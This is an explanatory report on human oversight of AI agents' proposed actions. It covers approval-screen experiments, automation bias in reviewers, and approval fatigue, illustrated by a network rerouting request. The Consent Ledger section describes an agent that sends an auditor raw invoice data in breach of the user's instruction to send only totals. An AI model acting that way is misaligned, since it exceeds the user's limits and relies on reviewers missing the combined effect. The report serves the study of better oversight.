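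In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) used a display that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each to a place in the agent's log. They compared it with the existing display, a long list of steps, in a study of 12 employees of a technology firm.

| | Existing display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
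| Average time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy improved from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37. The time saving is also uncertain, since its 95% interval includes no effect. The rise in confidence among people who were wrong is more worrying, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague.

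The new display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, even if the record was wrong. Participants who accepted wrong answers often justified this by calling the agent's process reasonable. Many checked the parts that were easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the 14:10 request, because its arithmetic is correct but its load figure is old.

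### The Consent Ledger study

The most relevant experiment on approval screens is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). It covers actions that look harmless alone but break a rule when combined with earlier steps. In one example, a user asks an AI agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks for permission to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Networks have a similar problem when two reroutes, each harmless alone, together overload a path.

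Eighty people each reviewed 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's rules, for a total of 960 decisions. The researchers divided them into four groups of 20, each with a different screen:

- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact action, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done, in order of time.
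- The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log in a different arrangement.

The ledger screen begins with the user's instruction, word for word, followed by the relevant history and the exact action. Just above the buttons, one statement combines the history and the action: the file came from raw invoice rows, and the action would send it to the auditor. The statement describes the effect without calling it a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction. Links lead to the events on which the statement is based.

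| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Chronological log | Consent Ledger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe proposals approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate proposals approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
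| Workload (self-rated, higher is heavier) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Brier score of the reviewers' own confidence | 0.210 | 0.187 | 0.164 | 0.143 |

Most of the improvement came with the added information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the conventional prompt and the log, and by another 8.3 points between the log and the ledger, which reorganised the same facts. After adjusting for task type and length and for differences between participants, the researchers estimate the effect of the reorganisation at −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the ledger may have prevented many unsafe approvals or none.

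The evidence for a time saving is a little stronger. The ledger cut decision time by an estimated 5.4 seconds compared with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. Reviewers rated their workload about the same with the ledger and the log, and much higher with either than with the conventional prompt. Better arrangement seems to save reviewers some searching, but they still have to read the evidence.

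In the longest tasks, with 12 steps, people approved 13 of 60 unsafe proposals with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. The ledger did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such proposals with either screen. One sentence may be too short to convey such a chain. An operator would face the same difficulty with a change that overloads one link, which delays a database, which makes calls fail.

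The lower approval rate for legitimate changes is a drawback, especially when bad proposals are rare. Suppose an operator team reviews 1,000 changes, of which 50 are unsafe, and decides at the rates in the table. With the ledger instead of the conventional prompt, it would approve about 15 fewer unsafe changes but reject about 55 more good ones. That is worthwhile if each bad change loses 50 and each good one gains 4, but not if the two amounts are equal. The real rates would probably differ, because people who rarely see an unsafe proposal may stop looking for one.

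The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Their tasks involved email, calendars, documents and purchasing, not network changes. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory. The study still supports giving network operators the original instruction, the exact action and its history, but its percentages don't apply to reviews of network changes.

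Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that supplies the ledger's facts. It records what the agent does without relying on the agent's own description, and tracks which data went into which file. For each proposed action it returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Among 120 violations, it flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without the user's own restriction to compare against, it caught 30 of them and raised three times as many false alarms. When it received only part of the data, it caught 51. A screen for network changes would also depend on a written list of limits and on complete telemetry.

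### A review screen for the rerouting request

The table below shows what the operator could see when opening the 14:10 request at 14:20. The right-hand column gives the basis for including each item. None of the evidence comes from network operators.

| Item | What the screen shows | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combined effect | At 14:22, about 137 Gb/s would need the link between Z and Y, which can carry 100 Gb/s. Voice from X to Y would take 26 ms instead of 14 ms. | Evidence, but uncertain: the step from log to ledger |
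| Original request | "Keep every link below 90%", with its author and date | Evidence: part of the step from detailed prompt to log |
| Exact change | One line in a template that 40 routers use, including X1 and Y1 | Evidence: the step from conventional to detailed prompt |
| Limits | Link load below 90%. Voice delay 20 ms. Maintenance on the path through Z starts at 15:00. | Indirect evidence: people rejected bad advice when they could see the conflict |
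| Data | Path through Z: 70 Gb/s, read at 14:17, rising by 1 Gb/s per minute. Direct link: 92 Gb/s, time of reading unknown. | Design judgement |
| Other differences | The test lab in X could reach the billing server. One router's alarm messages would no longer arrive. | Design judgement |
| Validation | Syntax and access rules passed. Reachability and loads calculated for 40 routers. No failures simulated. | Design judgement |
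| Alternatives | Do nothing: the direct link stays above its target, no forecast available. Move 5 Gb/s of file backups on X1 and Y1 only: direct link 87%, path through Z about 80%, not yet validated. | Design judgement: counter-arguments did not reliably improve decisions in experiments |
| Undo | Each router restores its old configuration after ten minutes without confirmation. Dropped calls stay dropped. | Design judgement |
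| Links | Each figure opens its source, for the same device and period | Evidence for faster checks, not for better decisions |
| AI system's score and rationale | 90 out of 100, too few past proposals to verify. Rationale available on request. | Design judgement, because some people use a score as a cut-off |

The 137 Gb/s total combines findings from separate checks. The path will carry about 75 Gb/s by 14:22, the reroute adds 30, and the eight other routers add 32. The main argument for putting the combined effect at the top is that an operator who had to collect these figures from three screens might well miss one.

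If a system calculates that a change would put 137 Gb/s on a 100 Gb/s link, it should reject the change automatically and send the operator a new proposal, such as moving the file backups. The operator's time is better spent on the rows that software can't settle, for example whether the test lab has a reason to reach the billing server. Hossain and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which software blocks clear violations and people decide the cases marked "unknown".

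The order of the rows is also a judgement, with the score last so that the operator reads the effect and the limits before seeing how confident the system is. Eleven rows are a lot to read while other alarms are waiting, and a company could reasonably collapse some of them for small changes. It should still show what is unknown or untested, because "time of reading unknown" and "no failures simulated" are the items most likely to make an operator ask a question.

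The top line is also the most dangerous part of the screen if it is wrong. Had the software used the 14:02 reading and counted only X1 and Y1, the line would read "85 Gb/s on a link of 100 Gb/s" and look just as reliable. Hossain and colleagues raise this risk and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries to test whether reviewers catch them. The statements in their study were correct, so the study can't show how many people would have opened the links and found a mistake.

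## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

An operator can have the 26 ms voice delay and the 20 ms limit side by side on the screen and still approve the 14:10 request because an AI system recommended it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it, or to miss a problem the automation did not flag. A better screen helps only if the operator looks at the evidence and gives it weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

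### Commission, omission and justified trust

Operators make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. As an example of omission, a router's alarm messages might stop arriving after a change. The AI system raises no alert because it monitors only link loads. The operator used to check the list of devices every hour and would have noticed the missing messages, but stopped doing so once the AI system was reporting most faults.

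One approval can involve both errors. If a request lists three side effects but omits the test lab's new route to the billing server, an operator who assumes the list is complete won't look for a fourth and will approve a change that should not go ahead.

Some wrong approvals come from missing information rather than automation bias. The original 14:10 request did not mention voice, so even a more sceptical operator would have made the same mistake without another way of knowing the limit.

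An operator can also be right to trust a recommendation that turns out to be wrong. Suppose 990 of 1,000 changes to backup traffic work as planned, and a failed one costs €200 to repeat. Even a perfect check would save an average of only €2 per request, less than the cost of 20 minutes of an operator's time. Approving these requests unchecked is reasonable even though ten of them will fail, and the company might ask why it sends them to a person. An approval suggests bias when evidence against the proposal was available and the possible harm justified looking for it.

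### Why people defer to automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of the work and leave people the tasks they could not automate, plus the tiring job of monitoring the rest. People then lose practice in the skills they need when the software fails, so they need more training than before. An operator who reroutes traffic by hand every week would know roughly how busy the path through Z is on a weekday afternoon. After a year of only approving proposals, the same operator may not notice that a reading of 55 Gb/s is unusual.

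*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the later experiments and gives three reasons for automation bias. People prefer the decision that takes the least mental effort, they tend to think the automation analyses a situation better than they can, and they try less hard when they share a task, whether with a colleague or a machine. In a network company, the operator may rely on the validation software to catch a bad change, while the engineers who wrote that software rely on the operator.

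Parasuraman and Manzey's review also covers complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than the same process under manual control. They regard complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention. Complacency appears mostly when several tasks compete for attention, as they do in a control room, and neither experience nor practice removes it.

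A long run without errors makes automation bias worse. If 5% of proposals are wrong, an operator who reviews 20 per shift sees about one bad proposal every shift. If the AI system improves and only 0.5% are wrong, the operator sees about one every ten shifts, and checking starts to seem pointless because it finds nothing in the other nine. There are far fewer bad proposals, but each one is probably more likely to be approved.

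Anchoring can mislead even an operator who checks. The first figure people see tends to pull their later estimates towards it. An operator who first sees a prediction of 85% utilization after the change may look at a new reading of 70 Gb/s and ask whether the proposal could still work. An operator who sees the 70 Gb/s first would probably never consider adding another 30 Gb/s to a path with a capacity of 100 Gb/s.

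Reviewers accept wrong recommendations for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Making a check quicker helps when operators skip it to save effort, but not when they see the conflicting figure and assume the AI system knows better. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that some people who made errors of commission did not take the contrary information into account, and some believed the automation had better judgement. Errors of omission came from reduced vigilance.

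### Experiments in simulated flight

The best-known experiment is an earlier one by the same three researchers, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red.

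Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
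| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score by five points, but students who used it made mistakes that those without it rarely or never made. Almost a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none. A network company that compared only average scores would see the improvement and miss the new errors.

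The results fit reduced responsibility better than saved effort as a cause of the errors. Students who felt less responsible because of the aid made more errors of both kinds, although the correlation doesn't show which came first. Students with the aid rated the task as equally difficult, reported the same effort, and tracked the target no better than students without it.

Professional pilots have made errors similar to those of students, who took part for course credit and had little to lose. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving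 the engine running would be safer. Operators' own accounts of how carefully they check are therefore unreliable.

### Mammograms and faulty suggestions

Medicine provides the closest evidence from experts who review a machine's suggestion about a single case. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results:

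| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly after a wrong suggestion. But the gap between the columns exaggerates the harm. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study did not compare these results with reading without AI. Correct suggestions may have raised accuracy in the left-hand column, and readers would have misjudged some of the images with wrong suggestions anyway. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

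The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment in which wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below what it was without AI. According to the review, people also defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. Network operators who check a reroute by hand have to look up loads, limits and planned work in different systems, so they probably have at least as much reason to defer as radiologists, who have the image in front of them.

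Radiologists also make errors of omission. In a study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI system had wrongly marked the case as clear. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. They had barely looked at the evidence, rather than weighing it and rejecting it. An approval screen that lists "no other services affected" could similarly keep an operator from looking where the problem is.

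### Physicians with current language models

Unlike mammography software, which gives a category, an LLM gives an answer in fluent prose and can answer questions about it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how physicians respond when an LLM's recommendations are wrong. From June to August 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs that included how to evaluate their output critically. Half received ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

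Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These scores also include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of them.

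The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped. The course may have helped a good deal, but it clearly did not make the physicians immune to automation bias.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over the 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

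That is a good trade overall, but physicians were much less reliable when the advice was wrong. When they had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. The figure was 92.0% when they thought none of the cited sources supported the LLM, and 34.8% when they thought at least one did. Each of these two figures rests on only about two dozen decisions, and the study does not prove that the citations caused the difference. Still, Chanda and colleagues reject the idea that the physicians deferred blindly, since they clearly distinguished good advice from bad. The physicians were misled mostly when a source seemed to support the mistake. Network operators face the same risk when an LLM correctly quotes an outdated design document.

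In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether a measure on tissue images was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. They switched to the AI system's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. These switches corrected 29 errors but replaced 38 correct judgements with wrong ones, so in this study the advice did more harm than good when it changed a decision.

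The reported automation bias rate is 7% (38 of 560). By the same calculation, which counts only right answers given up after wrong advice, the rate in the dermatology study would be about 2% (17 of 736). Both rates look small because their denominators include cases where the advice was right or the expert was already wrong. For a safety control, it is more useful to measure how often people give way when wrong advice conflicts with their own answer, which was about 35% of the time in the dermatology study.

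Some evidence from outside the laboratory also points against a large effect. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a real-world trial, software could not distinguish the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. But if physicians accepted a few wrong recommendations, the comparison would not detect them, because they would barely change the average note.

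### Air traffic controllers and the rejection of good advice

Air traffic control resembles network operation more than medicine does, since controllers watch a system that keeps changing and divide their attention between many objects. Parasuraman and Manzey describe a 2005 simulation in which experienced controllers used a device that warned them several minutes before two aircraft came too close. Near the end, the device failed, and considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device. This kind of error of omission is also the most likely error for an operator whose AI system usually finds faults first.

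Controllers can also reject good advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn recorded how controllers solved conflicts between aircraft in a simulator. They later replayed some of these solutions to the same controllers as automated advice, without revealing where they came from. The controllers rejected some of their own solutions.

An operator may reject an AI system's proposal for a reroute that they once chose themselves. Distrust of machines is one explanation. Another is that people don't always solve the same problem in the same way, so the operator might have chosen differently the second time even without advice. Either way, the rejection doesn't prove that the proposal was bad.

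The dermatology physicians also often ignored correct advice. Chanda and colleagues found that when the physicians were wrong and the LLM was right, they kept their wrong answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%). They gave up a right answer for a wrong one at almost the same rate. Warning such people to trust the AI system less could prevent some of those switches, but it could also lead them to ignore more correct advice.

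*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, summarizing earlier research, that false alarms often cause people to stop using automation. Parasuraman and Manzey write that trust falls sharply after a first failure and recovers slowly. But rejecting a proposal leaves the network in its current state, which may be more dangerous than the proposed change. Suppose last week's proposal to move file backups failed because of a wrong device name. This week the same proposal is correct and would reduce the load on the direct link from 92% to 87%. If the operator rejects it because of last week's failure and the load keeps rising, the link fills up and customers lose packets.

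### What an approval rate can show

Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The operator approves 30 of the wrong ones and rejects 38 of the 950 good ones.

| | Wrong proposals | Good proposals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 30 | 912 | 942 |
| Rejected | 20 | 38 | 58 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The approval rate is 942 out of 1,000, or 94.2%. An auditor cannot infer rubber-stamping, meaning approval without a check that could have led to a different decision, from this rate alone. A perfect reviewer would approve all 950 good proposals, which is a higher rate of 95%. If the AI system improved until only five proposals in 1,000 were wrong, perfect review would produce a rate of 99.5%.

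The same 94.2% could also come from someone who rejects 58 proposals at random:

| | Operator in the example | 58 random rejections | Perfect reviewer | Approves everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval rate | 94.2% | 94.2% | 95% | 100% |
| Wrong proposals approved, of 50 | 30 | About 47 | 0 | 50 |
| Good proposals rejected, of 950 | 38 | About 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct decisions | 93.2% | About 89.8% | 100% | 95% |

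The operator's review in the example is useful because it stops 20 bad changes, while random rejections would stop only about three. But 60% of the bad changes still get through. The company can't calculate these figures from the approval rate alone. It also needs to know which proposals were wrong.

The last row can also mislead, because approving everything gives 95% correct decisions, more than the operator achieves. As with the Consent Ledger, whether the review is worthwhile depends on what each error costs. At the earlier figures of €50,000 for approving a wrong recommendation and €4,000 for rejecting a correct one, the operator prevents losses of €1,000,000 and gives up gains of €152,000. If both errors cost the same, the review would cause a net loss.

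Even the 30 unsafe approvals don't measure automation bias directly, because operators might have missed some of the same problems when planning the changes without a recommendation. If operators working alone would have chosen 20 of those 30 changes, the AI system's influence accounts for at most the other ten. Better information or training in network planning would then help more than protection against the AI system's influence.

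### Deciding before seeing the advice

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have people decide before they see the AI system's answer. For the 14:10 request, the operator would first see the load on both paths, the limits and the planned maintenance, and would choose between moving calls, moving backups and waiting. The screen would show the AI system's proposal only after that choice. An operator who had chosen to move backups would then see that the AI system had proposed moving calls instead, and would have a reason to ask why.

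*Trusting the Tool* reports that earlier research found that interventions such as having people decide before they see the advice reduce over-reliance, but they do not remove it. The dermatologists in the study by Chanda and colleagues all answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in about 35% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it. Nobody in that study saw the advice first, so it can't show how much worse the figure would have been if they had. Deciding first may also make people defend their own answer, which could explain some of the cases where the dermatologists ignored good advice.

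If choosing an answer adds two minutes to each request, 1,000 requests take an extra 33 hours. The data also get two minutes older, and in that time the path through Z loses another 2 Gb/s of spare capacity. During an attack, the delay could do more damage than a wrong filter. The method therefore suits a small number of changes that could do great harm. Using it for 50 of the 1,000 requests would add less than two hours.

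### Prompts, forced checks and a second person

Telling people to verify the advice did not work in the second experiment in Skitka's report to NASA. The 144 students flew either alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, and some had learned in training that they must verify each one. On average, students followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions and missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Neither the on-screen prompt nor the training instruction made a significant difference to either figure.

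Adding a second person did not help either. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. A company that adds a second reviewer who has other alarms to handle should expect a similar result. If each review takes three minutes, a second reviewer adds 50 hours of work per 1,000 requests. Two people who decide separately might do better, but Skitka did not test that.

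A check is harder to skip if the operator has to enter the result. For example, the software could keep the approval button inactive until the operator reads and enters the current load on the path through Z. Aviation Today mentions weak evidence for this. In one study, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's state automatically. The article presents the shutdowns as errors but gives few details. A paper checklist forces the crew to look at the instruments, so it may have prevented some of the mistakes.

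At one minute per request, such a check would take about 17 hours per 1,000 requests. It also covers only the figure the software requires. An operator who has just entered the right load may feel the review is complete and never look at voice delay.

Software can instead direct attention to the doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI and could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgement of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested these aids together, so it's not clear which of them helped.

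If reading the light takes ten seconds, operators would spend under three hours on it per 1,000 requests, less time than any other remedy with a measured benefit would take. But the deliberate errors in the trial were clinical mistakes that another LLM had a chance of recognising. Three models that all lack the voice limit would give the 14:10 request a green light, and the operator would then have even less reason to check it.

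### Training and accountability

One kind of training did help in the experiment with pairs. Before flying, some students learned that people rely too much on automated aids, what errors of commission and omission are, and how to prevent them. They still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed after the normal training. The training had no effect on errors of omission, probably because people's attention can lapse even when they know about the problem.

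The explanation took minutes, so it would be easy to add to any course. In the trial with faulty ChatGPT advice, the 20 hours of training covered much more, yet the advice still had a large effect. A network company could instead have operators practise on real proposals from its own records, including ones that turned out to be wrong. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice supports this, as does Parasuraman and Manzey's report that complacency falls sharply when the automation's reliability varies over time, but neither is a test of such a course. Training ten operators for four hours twice a year would take 80 working hours, some of which they should spend planning changes with the AI system switched off.

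In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Operators are accountable in this sense only if somebody examines their decisions afterwards. Examining 50 out of 1,000 decisions for 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours, plus the time operators spend explaining them.

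Which decisions a company examines matters as much as the time. If it asks for explanations only after an approved change has caused an outage, operators will learn that rejecting a proposal is safe for them. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, an operator could cut unsafe approvals from 30 to 15 while rejecting 300 more good changes, and would never have to explain those rejections. The sample of decisions it examines should therefore include rejected proposals, along with what happened to the network after each rejection.

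## Approval fatigue: how volume and time pressure weaken review

Most remedies for automation bias take operator time. Suppose a careful review takes six minutes, or about half a minute for each of the 11 rows on the review screen for the 14:10 request. In an 8-hour shift of 480 minutes, one operator can review 480 ÷ 6 = 80 changes. If the AI system sends 200 requests during that shift, the operator has 480 ÷ 200 = 2.4 minutes for each, enough to read about four of the 11 rows.

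Even 80 is optimistic, because it leaves no time for breaks, alarms or phone calls. An operator who can spend half the shift on approvals has time for 40.

An operator with too many requests can hurry, or can spend six minutes on each and let the rest wait. At 200 requests per shift, 25 arrive every hour and the operator finishes ten, so the queue grows by 15 an hour. After four hours, 60 requests are waiting and a new one will wait six hours, by which time its load readings are useless. Even on a day with only 80 requests, a cable break can trigger 20 of them within a few minutes, and the last one then waits almost two hours.

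### Four causes with different remedies

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that follows many approval requests. The term covers several problems that look the same in an approval log. Suppose an operator has approved 30 harmless moves of file backups and then approves the 14:10 request, which moves voice calls, after a two-second glance. The operator may have stopped reading because the requests all look alike (habituation), been tired at the end of a night shift, had too much to keep in mind at once (overload), or had too little time before the direct link filled up (deadline pressure).

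| Cause | What is likely to help | What is unlikely to help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Fewer repeated requests, and a display that highlights how this one differs from the last | A break, because the next request looks just as familiar |
| Tiredness | Breaks, shorter turns at reviewing, a handover to a colleague | A new screen design |
| Overload | Fewer tasks at once, and software that calculates the combined effect | More detail on the screen |
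| Deadline pressure | More reviewers at peak times, or a temporary measure that buys time | A reminder to be careful |

These pairings follow from the causes. Few studies have tested the remedies separately, partly because researchers often don't separate the causes. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, distinguishes acute fatigue, which passes after rest, from chronic fatigue, and finds that the literature is unclear about which kind alarm fatigue is. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* adds that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

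*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* includes nurses' accounts of habituation. One intensive-care nurse would simply silence an alarm that had been sounding for days for the same patient. Another compares habituation to building up a tolerance, and recalls a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly fell. Staff noticed the drop late because someone had silenced the alarm.

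Overload has a firmer basis in psychology. According to research summarised in *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), people can keep only about four items in working memory when they can't rehearse them, and acute stress narrows their attention. To judge the 14:10 request, an operator has to combine at least five items: the load, its rate of increase, the voice limit, the maintenance at 15:00 and the eight other affected routers.

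Timing can add to the overload. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. An operator will probably also be quick to dismiss an approval request that appears while they are tracing a fault.

### Deadlines, and what happens when nobody answers

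Some deadlines come from events on the network, such as an attack in progress, and others come from the review system. In the 14:10 example, the load reading stayed usable for only five minutes, but a careful review takes six. Making operators decide within five minutes would give them fresher data but lead to worse decisions, which is another reason to test the load again at approval instead.

Every review system with a deadline also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule at a specialist hospital in Shanghai, where software checks every outpatient prescription. For one class of warnings, a physician who disagrees must give a reason, and a pharmacist reviews the case if one is online. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within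 30 seconds, the prescription goes ahead.

In 2024, 295 of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to a pharmacist (21%) ran into this time limit, and the hospital issued 221 of them before a pharmacist had made a decision. A network company with the same rule would apply unreviewed changes mostly at its busiest moments, when operators are least able to answer. Rejecting changes that get no answer is usually safer, but it could let a link fill up or an attack continue. The company has to choose the default for each type of change before an emergency.

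### Hospital alarms and reminders

Hospitals have the longest record of staff facing more signals than they can handle. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites earlier counts of about 820 and as many as 1,503 alarms per intensive-care patient per day. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* cites a maximum of 350 per bed, so the figure varies a good deal with the ward and the equipment. Earlier studies found that more than 80% of alarms required no action.

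A nurse who stops paying attention to alarms takes no action, while an inattentive operator clicks "approve" and changes the network. The underlying problem is similar, because in both jobs the habitual response has nearly always been harmless. However, the percentages for alarms don't apply to approval requests.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether overload or habituation causes alert fatigue. The study analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. The clinicians received reminders, such as for a vaccination that was due, and warnings about drug interactions and allergies. If overload is the cause, clinicians with more or harder work should accept fewer alerts, and if habituation is the cause, clinicians should accept a new alert less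 often as the months pass.

The results favoured overload as the explanation. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. If that pattern holds, clinicians who see five reminders per visit accept them about half as often as those who see three (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits per year made no clear difference. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six newly introduced reminders, which was for flu vaccination, where demand is seasonal.

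So the number of requests may be a poor guide to fatigue. Ten requests spread over a shift could do less harm than five that arrive during one fault. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder overrode the next one for the same patient 87.9% of the time, but this doesn't necessarily show fatigue, because a good reason to skip a test in March may still be good in June. Ancker and colleagues had no data on interruptions or time pressure, and they didn't check which overrides were mistakes. But they cite a trial in which the response to one type of alert fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation does occur in some settings.

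Acceptance was below 1% for drug warnings, much lower than for reminders. Earlier research found that physicians overrode 49 to 96% of alerts. Many of these overrides were justified because the physician had information about the patient that the software lacked.

There is less evidence on tiredness. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024 and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. That suggests total exposure isn't the main factor, but the sample was small and the nurses rated their own alarm fatigue. The comparison also can't show whether a nurse is less alert in the eighth hour of a shift than in the first.

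### When people keep responding

Some of the hospital evidence does not point to a collapse in how staff respond to alarms. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments in October and November 2023. The two larger departments averaged one every 30 seconds. More than 85% of alarms were technical, such as those caused by a loose sensor.

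Staff confirmed the most severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. For every 100 additional alarms per hour, the median rose by about 0.8 seconds for the most severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. Staff apparently kept responding quickly to urgent alarms by letting the others wait longer.

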